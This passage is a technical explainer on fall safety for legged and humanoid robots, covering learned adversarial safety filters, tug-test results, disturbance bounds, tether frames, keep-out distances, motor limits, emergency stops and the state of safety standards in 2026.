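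No published proof appears to cover a complete walking robot with a learned policy. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (September 2026) still wrote that grid methods scale poorly and that barrier functions for nonlinear robots need case-by-case analysis. Their own quadruped filter was a trained network. Learned filters now handle all 36 variables of a quadruped, compared with six for exact methods, but they lack the proof that exact methods provide.

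### From certified cars to learned filters for quadrupeds

Early filters for legged robots combined learning with a simplified model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) let a quadruped practise new gaits on real hardware. The robot switched to a recovery policy when it came close to falling, and resumed practising only when the model predicted no further trouble. It fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes. The paper also proves a limit on how much an inaccurate model can harm task performance in systems with linear equations, but it doesn't prove a limit on the number of falls.

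In *ISAACS* (2022), Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac trained a safety controller and an adversary against each other, then added a filter that guarantees safety against any disturbance within a given bound. Before accepting an action, the filter calculates a region that must contain the vehicle under every such disturbance. If the region contains no obstacle, the filter accepts the action. On a simulated car described by five variables, this filter had no violations, while purely learned filters occasionally failed. The guarantee made the filter cautious, and it overrode the driver about five times as often as an exact reachability filter.

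The gameplay filter of Nguyen and colleagues does without a guaranteed safe region to handle a whole quadruped. In training, a safety network learns to bring the robot to a crouch without falling while an adversary pushes any part of the torso with up to 50 N. When the real robot walks, a computer simulates its next three seconds about 3.5 times per second. In each simulation, the ordinary walking program acts first and then the safety network takes over, while the adversary pushes throughout. If the simulated robot reaches the crouch, the real robot keeps walking; otherwise, the safety network takes control of it.

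Requiring the robot to reach a stable crouch is very important. A version of the filter that only checked for a fall within the simulated period did worse than no filter when that period was short. The pendulum has the same problem, since a robot at 7 cm passes a 0.2-second check.

### Tugging tests with the gameplay filter

The team pulled a Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 by a rope while it walked towards a goal. They also tested it on a slope with two foam mounds, 5 and 15 cm high, although it had trained only on flat ground.

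| Control | Rope runs without a fall | Tugs withstood | Tugs up to about 55 N withstood | Uneven-ground runs without a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 33 of 35 | 10 of 10 |
| Filter using a learned estimate of V | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 10 of 15 | 5 of 10 |
| No filter | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 10 |

The gameplay filter's three falls all came at peaks above 50 N, the lowest at 52.7 N. This closely matches its training limit, though two falls in 35 tugs are compatible with a fall rate of up to 17% at the usual 95% confidence limit. The filter also slowed the robot. Successful runs on uneven ground took 41 seconds on average with the filter and 16 seconds without one.

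The walking program in these tests was a simple hand-written gait that fell in every rope run, so it left a lot of room for improvement. A test on the Unitree Go2 compared the gameplay filter with a stronger baseline, the manufacturer's own controller. The filter avoided a fall in 8 of 10 rope runs, and the manufacturer's controller did so in 7 of 10. Both stayed up in all five runs with forces below 50 N. The filter withstood one tug of 215 N, while the strongest the manufacturer's controller withstood was 135 N, but ten runs each can't establish which is safer.

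Another test on the S40 compared the largest tugs each policy withstood from four directions. The safety network withstood 101 to 150 N. A network trained with random forces and no adversary withstood 43 to 72 N, which is good evidence for adversarial training. But a simple position controller holding the crouch withstood 140 to 174 N, more than the safety network in all four directions, so the crouch evidently provides a large part of the protection. Some of these figures may be underestimates, because it is difficult to pull harder on a robot that moves with the rope.

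Nguyen and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the finished filter, again with a 50 N limit. The simulated robot stayed up in only 3% of 1,000 runs, compared with 84% to 89% under random forces with the same limit. The filter therefore does not protect the robot from every force up to 50 N, even in the simulator it trained in. The real rope tests don't contradict this, because a person pulling a rope is unlikely to reproduce the adversary's sequence of forces.

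The filter's method is rigorous when a simulated run ends in a fall. The run shows that forces within the limit can topple the robot if it carries on, at least as far as the simulator is accurate. A run that ends safely is much weaker evidence that the robot is safe, because it shows only that one attack failed.

### Convergence does not prove safety

*MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tries to give this kind of training a firmer mathematical basis. When a controller and an adversary learn together, they can get stuck in a cycle where each undoes the other's latest improvement. MAGICS lets the adversary learn faster than the controller, and the network that scores them accounts for how both will respond to its scores.

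The team proves that training then converges to a local minimax solution if it starts close enough to one and the learning rates shrink suitably. At such a solution, the adversary can't do more damage by changing its weights slightly, and the controller can't improve its result with a slight change once the adversary has adapted.

A simple example shows why this says nothing about falling. Suppose that the controller has one weight, a, the adversary has one weight, b, and near zero the robot's safety margin is:

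margin = −1 − a² + b²

The controller is trained to increase the margin and settles at a = 0, while the adversary is trained to decrease it and settles at b = 0. Training has converged as the theorem guarantees, but the margin is −1, which means the robot falls. A much better controller may exist at a = 5, but small improvements will never lead there. The opposite error can also occur, where a local solution has a positive margin only because the adversary has not found a much stronger attack.

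One version of MAGICS lost about 21% of its games against its own adversary, even on a single-joint pendulum, which is simple enough for exact methods. It lost some of those games because it didn't swing the pendulum up in time. The version with ordinary training lost 47% against its own adversary, so the new method still helped.

On a real Go2, the team trained with forces of up to 50 N. The robot then stayed up while a person pulled it from different angles for 25 seconds, with peaks above 120 N. A robot trained with the ISAACS method fell under a smaller peak. The paper gives no success rate, so chance may explain part of the difference. For comparison, the Go2's standard controller withstood 135 N in the gameplay tests.

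A robot trained to 50 N can withstand a person pulling with 120 N, probably because the training adversary applies its 50 N at the worst place and moment and in the worst direction, whereas a person pulls on one attachment point and reacts slowly. This doesn't mean the robot is safe under all forces up to 120 N.

### A filter for jumping a gap

A filter that only prevents falls can keep a robot from doing its task. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a Go2 that has to cross a 25 cm gap. Its task policy can only make it walk straight ahead, so the filter has to turn the walk into a jump.

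The filter uses two learned values. The stay value estimates whether the robot, from its current state, can remain safely on the far side. The reach value estimates whether it can get to such a state without falling. Before the crossing, a barrier condition limits how fast the reach value may drop, and the filter picks the action closest to the task policy's that meets this condition. After landing, it does the same with the stay value. A second network estimates the worst disturbance for each proposed action, so the filter needs no equations for the robot's motion.

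The team ran 1,000 simulated attempts per filter, with trained adversaries applying forces of up to 30 N anywhere on the torso.

| What the filter protects | Avoided failure | Reached the far side | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only safety | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reaching the far side safely | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Reaching it and staying safe there | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

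With the safety-only filter, the robot hardly ever crossed. With the filter designed only to reach the far side, it usually got there but often fell on landing. The full filter clearly worked best but still failed in 13% of attempts. It was also tested against the same adversary it uses in its own calculations, and a new one trained against the finished filter might do much more damage, as happened with the gameplay filter. The real Go2 made the jump too, but the paper gives no success rate for hardware.

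Oh and colleagues prove that, from almost every state where success is possible, an ideal version of the filter keeps success possible under any disturbance within the bound. The proof requires a technical condition on the edge of the safe set. If the robot reaches a state from which it can stay on the far side, it stays there permanently. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot will ever jump, since a task policy that stands still also keeps success possible.

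The proof assumes exact values, and the paper states that the guarantees don't automatically extend to learned ones, so the 13% failure rate doesn't contradict the proof. Similarly, Wu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter, one that replaces every unsafe action and leaves every safe one alone, doesn't put a robot at a disadvantage against an opponent that also plays safely. But their quadrupeds use a filter trained by MAGICS, and nobody has shown that this filter is perfect, so the proof doesn't necessarily apply to them.

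### The case for filters without a proof

The argument for these filters is reasonable. Exact methods can't handle a complete quadruped, so the practical alternatives are a simplified model, random training or no filter. A simplified model can be wrong just when a strong pull takes the robot far from its normal gait. Random training did much worse than adversarial training in the S40's rope tests.

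Nguyen and colleagues also defend designing for the worst case in a stated range. They point out that engineers certify a lift for every load up to 300 kg, not for 95% of them. The public can understand that kind of promise, and any fall within the stated range counts as a product failure. If the filter is too cautious, the designers can narrow the range. Each time the gameplay filter intervenes, it records the simulated fall that triggered the intervention, so engineers can check whether intervening made sense.

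The comparison with lifts is a good argument for setting worst-case standards, but it doesn't show that a learned filter meets them. A lift would not pass inspection if one permitted way of loading it caused failure 97% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues accept this and advise against relying on their filter alone where a failure would be unacceptable, because an adversary that falls short of the worst case can make a dangerous action look safe. A learned filter makes more sense as an additional layer, with physical protection for people if it fails. Engineers can also measure its failure rate by repeated trials, but the result is the kind of "95% of loads" assurance that worst-case design was meant to avoid.

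### Every guarantee assumes a limit on the disturbance

Whether engineers prove a safe set or train a filter, they first have to choose which disturbances it covers.

| Method | Disturbances covered |
|---|---|
| Pendulum example | Horizontal forces up to 20 N at the centre of mass |
| Gameplay filter | Forces up to 50 N on the torso |
| MAGICS | Tugging forces up to 50 N |
| Gap-jumping filter | Forces up to 30 N on the torso |
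| Lin and colleagues' navigation filter | Model errors within a bound estimated from recent motion |
| Yang and colleagues' recovery filter | Model errors up to a fixed size |

A worst-case proof handles ropes better than random training does, as long as the force stays within the proof's bound. It doesn't need a model of the rope, because it allows the force to change in any way, including in response to the robot's movements. The pendulum proof allows the force to drop suddenly to zero, so it covers even a rope that snaps, as long as the tension was never above 20 N.

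But a snagged rope can easily exceed the bound. In the earlier example, a 35 kg robot reached the end of a strong rope while walking at 1 m/s, and the force peaked at 592 N, almost twelve times the gameplay filter's training limit. The force took 0.09 seconds to peak, while the filter makes a decision only every 0.29 seconds.

Choosing a larger bound F doesn't necessarily help, because the pendulum's safe set shrinks as F grows and disappears just above 49 N, the static limit from the leverage calculation. Safety at 592 N without a step can't be proved because the claim is false. Allowing steps would raise the limit but not remove it.

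A robot can also meet a kind of disturbance that the proof or filter doesn't cover. The gameplay filter's adversary pushes only on the torso, so the filter doesn't account for even a light vine around a shin. The pendulum proof assumes that the feet carry the robot's full weight, so a support line pulling straight up invalidates it even without any sideways force. If the line carries 200 N of the robot's 343 N weight and moves along with the robot, the safe set for a 20 N sideways pull shrinks from 5.9 cm to 0.2 cm on either side.

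For a planned tether, engineers can use hardware to make the assumption true. A link that opens at 15 N keeps the pull of a horizontal leash within the pendulum's 20 N bound, provided that the link opens reliably and nothing else pulls hard at the same time. Without the link, the 35 kg robot would have to walk at no more than 0.15 m/s to keep the first jerk below 20 N, even on the stretchy 500 N/m leash from the earlier example, and it would then have to stop pulling. A bramble or a loose cable on the ground has no such link, so no one can prove in advance how hard it will pull.

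## Physical limits that hold whatever the controller does

A breakaway link protects a robot from a rope however badly the policy behaves, because the protection depends only on the link's strength. Distance, fences, motor limits and power switches can protect people in a similar way. Together they set a physical safety envelope, which limits where the robot can reach, how fast it can move and how much energy it can deliver, whatever joint targets the policy outputs.

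### Energy and distance

Take a humanoid the size of a Unitree H1, 1.8 m tall and 47 kg, with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor. If it falls flat, gravity releases at most:

E = m · g · h = 47 × 9.81 × 0.9 = 415 J

The same robot walking at 1 m/s has only 23.5 J of kinetic energy, so it can do far more harm by falling on someone than by bumping into them. If it tips over like a stiff rod, its head hits the floor at √(3 · g · 1.8), or 7.3 m/s.

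The 415 J is an upper limit only when the robot's motors are off. A joint that applies the H1's maximum torque of 360 newton-metres through one radian adds another 360 J, and it can do so again with the next kick.

Manufacturers give little help with distances. Unitree's *G1宣传册* (2025), a brochure for the smaller G1, tells users to keep a sufficient safe distance but gives no number. In Unitree's *G1 Brochure* (2025), the English version, a mistranslation asks for this distance between the robot and itself. A simple formula is:

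keep-out distance = L + a + v · t

L is the robot's height and a is the length of its arm, included because the robot may fall with an arm stretched above its head. The top speed is v, and t is the time from the start of the trouble until the robot stops, including the time someone needs to notice. The G1's arm is about 0.45 m long, which scales to 0.6 m for a 1.8 m robot.

| Situation | Calculation | Distance |
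|---|---|---|
| Standing robot falls | 1.8 + 0.6 | 2.4 m |
| Robot walks at 1 m/s and stops within 2 s | 2.4 + 1 × 2 | 4.4 m |
| The same, while a person walks towards it at 1.5 m/s | 4.4 + 1.5 × 2 | 7.4 m |
| Robot runs at 3 m/s and stops within 2 s | 2.4 + 3 × 2 | 8.4 m |

The speed in the formula has to be the highest the robot can reach, because a faulty policy may ignore its velocity command. Unitree's *G1 User Manual* gives a maximum of 2 m/s and mentions a lower limit used in practice for safety. The formula could use the lower limit only if that limit works independently of the policy.

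The stopping time also has to come from something other than the policy. If nothing else can stop the robot, it may keep walking, with only a barrier to limit how far it goes. The formula leaves out parts that break off and fly, such as the piece of leg that Unitree's H2-X lost on stage.

### When the robot hangs from a frame

A line from a fixed anchor shortens the keep-out distance as long as the line holds. Suppose 0.7 m of rope connects the anchor to the robot's shoulders, and its feet reach 1.5 m from the shoulders. No part of the robot can then get more than 2.2 m from the anchor, however it moves.

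A portable frame can tip over, as REK's did in July 2025. An anchor 2.3 m above the middle of a base 1 m deep would land 2.8 m from where the middle of the base stood. The robot can reach another 2.2 m beyond that, so people would have to stay 5 m away, about twice the distance needed for a standing robot that falls. The frame can also roll if its wheels are unlocked.

A moderate swing can tip such a frame. If the frame weighs 40 kg and the 47 kg robot swings like a weight on a string, the frame starts to tip when the swing reaches about 24° from vertical. A base 2 m deep raises that angle to about 53°. Bolting the frame down or using a ceiling hoist largely removes this hazard, but the robot can then work in only one place.

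The line itself has to hold much more than the robot's weight. If the robot drops a distance s before a line of stiffness k catches it, the peak force is:

F = m · g · (1 + √(1 + 2 · k · s / (m · g)))

If the robot falls 0.3 m before the line goes taut, and the line's stiffness is 10,000 N/m, the peak force in the line is about 2,190 N, or 4.7 times the robot's weight. A softer line of 2,000 N/m lowers the peak to about 1,340 N but stretches by 67 cm, so the robot needs almost a metre of room to fall. A line with less slack shortens the drop but can disturb the robot's walking.

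Unitree's *Guidelines for Installation and Use of Protective Brackets/Ropes* describes a wheeled frame for the company's quadrupeds, with bottom bars 1 m long and side bars 1.6 m high. It recommends ropes that are slack during walking but hold a fallen robot about 20 cm off the floor. It gives no load rating for the ropes or the frame.

### Starting a robot on a support line

The G1 manual sets out the start-up in this order:

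1. Thread the rope through the buckles on both shoulders and raise the robot until its feet are off the floor.
2. Switch on the power and bring the robot into its ready posture.
3. Lower it until its feet touch the floor, then start the control program. The robot begins to step on the spot.
4. Release the hook once the movement is stable.

MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree H1 User Manual*, from Unitree's German distributor, lists the steps for the H1 in much the same order. It also requires the body to be stable before the operator starts the walking mode. Neither sequence requires the rope to be slack, so it could still be carrying much of the robot's weight when the controller starts to balance.

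AgiBot's *Startup Guide* for the X2 humanoid is stricter, requiring both feet to be fully on the ground and the rope to have slack to spare before the operator switches on balance control. This is a better rule because the rope is no longer pulling on the robot when the controller takes over. The guide specifies only 0.5 m of clear space around a robot about to stand up from the floor. That may be enough for the planned movement, but a falling G1, for comparison, can reach almost 1.8 m.

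Years before REK's accident, Unitree's *GO1 User Manual* (2021) warned users not to lift this quadruped after switching to sport mode, because it might move unpredictably and injure people. The guide to protective frames describes a better response, in which a quadruped switches to a fall protection mode if lifted while standing or walking.

Developers who want to run their own policies on the H1 must turn off its built-in controller by putting the robot into a development mode, and the MYBOTSHOP manual requires the robot to be hanging when they do so. A developer who then starts a walking policy without lowering the robot makes the mistake that Cix Liv of REK described. If the built-in controller is still on, the two programs send conflicting commands and the robot may jitter. This conflict could also have caused the thrashing in the May 2025 video, though there is no direct evidence for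 it.

A force sensor in the hook could enforce the right order by blocking the walking program until the line carries less than, say, 5% of the robot's weight (23 N for the 47 kg robot). Operators would need a deliberate override for policies trained to start in the air, like HAFO.

### Torque and speed limits in the motors

Motor drives, the electronics that feed current to each motor, can limit torque and speed even if the policy commands more. Engineers need to know how hard the robot hits to choose these limits. *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), a safety guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, reports tests in which engineers walked a G1 into a force gauge at about 1 m/s. Average peak forces ranged from 170 N at an elbow to 530 N at the robot's belly. The guide compares these forces with the pain thresholds in ISO 10218-2, the 2025 standard for installed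 industrial robots, which are 220 N for a person's abdomen, 280 N for the hand and 440 N for the thigh.

China's new humanoid standards recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, according to Beijing Daily. In a simple springy collision, force is proportional to speed, so the G1's 530 N would fall to about 265 N at that limit. That is below the thresholds for the hand and thigh but above the one for the abdomen. But the gauge was probably stiffer than a real abdomen, so the force on a person would be lower. The limit looks reasonable for a small robot that stays upright, but it does little about falls, because a 47 kg robot releases 415 J when it falls over, even if it was moving slowly.

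Arms need their own speed limit. When the G1's hand moved down about 30 cm in 0.7 seconds, it hit the gauge with 190 N. When it covered the same distance in half the time, it hit with about 500 N. By interpolation, hand speed would have to be limited to about 0.5 m/s to keep the force near the lower thresholds. For a 0.45 m arm with the elbow still, the shoulder could then turn at no more than 1.1 radians per second.

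Arms this slow would help little in a fall. They would take 1.4 seconds to turn 1.5 radians to protect the head, while the falling rod in the earlier example landed after 0.88 seconds. A separate limit for emergencies would solve this, but a false alarm could then cause a fast arm movement next to a person.

A torque limit caps how hard the arm can push steadily. At 25 newton-metres, a 0.45 m arm pushes with at most 56 N and can still hold the G1's rated 3 kg load at full stretch if the arm itself isn't too heavy. But an arm already moving fast can hit much harder than 56 N, so the drives need to limit both torque and speed.

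Limits on the legs matter more because the legs keep the robot upright. To move its centre of pressure 10 cm forward of its ankles, the 47 kg robot needs a combined 46 newton-metres from its ankles. In the pendulum model, it can then absorb a push of up to 15.5 newton-seconds without stepping. If the drives limit the ankles to a combined 30 newton-metres, this drops to 10.1 newton-seconds.

A limit on leg speed can make a recovery step too late. If it delays the step by 0.2 seconds, the capture point (where the robot has to put its foot to come to a stop) ends up almost twice as far from the centre of pressure, so the slower legs have to take a much longer step. Engineers can limit the arms quite strictly, but the legs of a useful biped will therefore probably always be strong enough to hurt someone.

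### Why switching off the power is not safe

Machine-safety rules usually treat a machine without power as safe. A robot arm bolted to the floor stops when it loses power, and its brakes hold it in place, but a standing humanoid collapses. The Fraunhofer guide describes how poorly existing standards fit humanoids. ISO 13482, for service robots, calls for construction that keeps the robot stable in all circumstances. The emergency-stop requirements for driverless industrial trucks are hard to apply to humanoids, as is the idea of a "safe condition" after power loss in the US standard for industrial mobile robots.

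An emergency stop can therefore protect a person from a thrashing arm but make the whole robot fall on them. In its guide to protective frames, Unitree warns users not to press the emergency stop unless a rope is holding the quadruped, because the fall would seriously damage the robot and the free warranty wouldn't cover it. An operator who may have to pay for the robot has a reason to hesitate, and if the robot is moving at 1 m/s, every second of hesitation adds a metre to the keep-out distance.

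The H1's stop command puts the robot into damping mode. MYBOTSHOP says the robot then descends slowly to the ground, but in Meng and colleagues' simulations the smaller G1 still landed hard in this mode. The manual's hanging shutdown avoids such a fall because the rope is already under tension when the operator switches to damping. According to the manual, the H1 also falls if either of its two batteries runs out, and no stop command prevents this.

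Agility Robotics uses a Category 1 stop for its humanoid Digit, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has halted and then cuts the power. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that this lets the robot stop without falling over. But a biped standing upright needs power to balance, so to switch off safely it must first reach a posture that is stable without power, such as sitting, or have something to hold it up.

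A Category 1 stop also takes longer than cutting the power immediately, and it depends on a working balance controller. If the policy has failed, the robot may fall during the stop. A safety controller needs a time limit after which it cuts the power, and the keep-out distance has to allow for the robot's movement during that time.

### Separate safety controllers, fences and person detection

Digit has a separate safety controller that meets performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. At this level, a safety function fails dangerously less than once per million hours on average. Engineers can support this figure with known component failure rates, backup circuits and self-checks instead of the three million hours of trouble-free walking that a purely statistical test would take. But the figure applies to functions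 such as triggering a stop, not to how often Digit falls.

Humanoids in industry have mostly worked apart from people. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, a humanoid maker describes the barriers as about waist high. They stop people from wandering in, but a tall robot can fall across them. If the 1.8 m robot falls while standing against a 1 m barrier, its upper body and outstretched arm can reach about 1.4 m past the barrier, so either the robot or the people have to stay that far back from it. A full-height fence strong enough to withstand the impact would save this space but remove most of the advantage of a robot built to work among people.

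Person detection is meant to keep that advantage. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Digit 5, which Agility presented in September 2026, continuously looks for people and moves away, stops or sits down when it detects them. Sitting reduces the energy that a later fall can release. If it lowers the 47 kg robot's centre of mass from 0.9 m to 0.4 m, that energy is at most 184 J.

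The robot loses working time whenever somebody passes, which could be often in a busy warehouse. With the 2 seconds assumed above, it also has to detect a person from 7.4 m away if they are walking towards each other, and a shelf or corner may block the view. A robot that is already stumbling may be unable to sit down. Detection can reduce how often people are within reach of a fall, but it can't guarantee that they stay out of reach unless the building's layout does too.

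### Standards in late 2026

Safety standards for balancing robots are still in development. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that work on standards lagged behind the technology. The published standards documents cover only parts of the problem.

| Document | Status | Pushes and tethers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1, industrial robots | Published February 2025 | Covers stability in general; not written for humanoids |
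| ISO 18646-5, legged robot performance | Approved July 2026 | Not for checking safety requirements |
| ASTM WK86916, disturbance tests | Proposed in 2023, unpublished | Would test resistance to disturbances |
| ISO 25785-1, balancing industrial robots | Committee draft | Public abstract mentions neither |

ISO 10218-1 applies only to industrial settings and excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach (ISO, 2025). Fraunhofer IPA concludes that the standard doesn't cover humanoids, though manufacturers can borrow its force limits and safety functions.

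ISO 18646-5 is for legged robots, but it lets users choose which kinds of performance to test, according to ISO's abstract of the final draft. A manufacturer could therefore report good results on stairs without testing anything else. An older ISO report on service robots, ISO/TR 23482-1 (2020), includes stability tests in which the robot brakes, accelerates and turns on flat or sloping ground. These test the effects of the robot's own motion, which are quite different from those of an unexpected pull.

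The ASTM proposal comes closest to requiring the right evidence. Bowen Weng told ASTM (2023) that its main aim was to make robots safe enough to interact with people in commercial and industrial settings. But ASTM's project page lists no ballot, the vote a draft needs to become a standard. Even if the test method is published, manufacturers will have to use it only if a law, contract or safety standard requires it.

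ISO 25785-1 could do that for industrial robots. ISO notes in its definition that these robots could become unstable without power, so the draft at least starts from the right problem. It is meant to cover all significant hazards in intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. That seems to include a fall after a shove or on a support line, but the abstract doesn't specify what evidence a manufacturer would have to provide. A second part will cover installation in particular workplaces, where fences and support frames would matter most.

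European standards bodies plan to adopt the first part too, in a project that began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* (2026). Fraunhofer IPA expected publication in 2028. Until then, it advises manufacturers to draw on other standards and explain clearly which requirements they have adopted.
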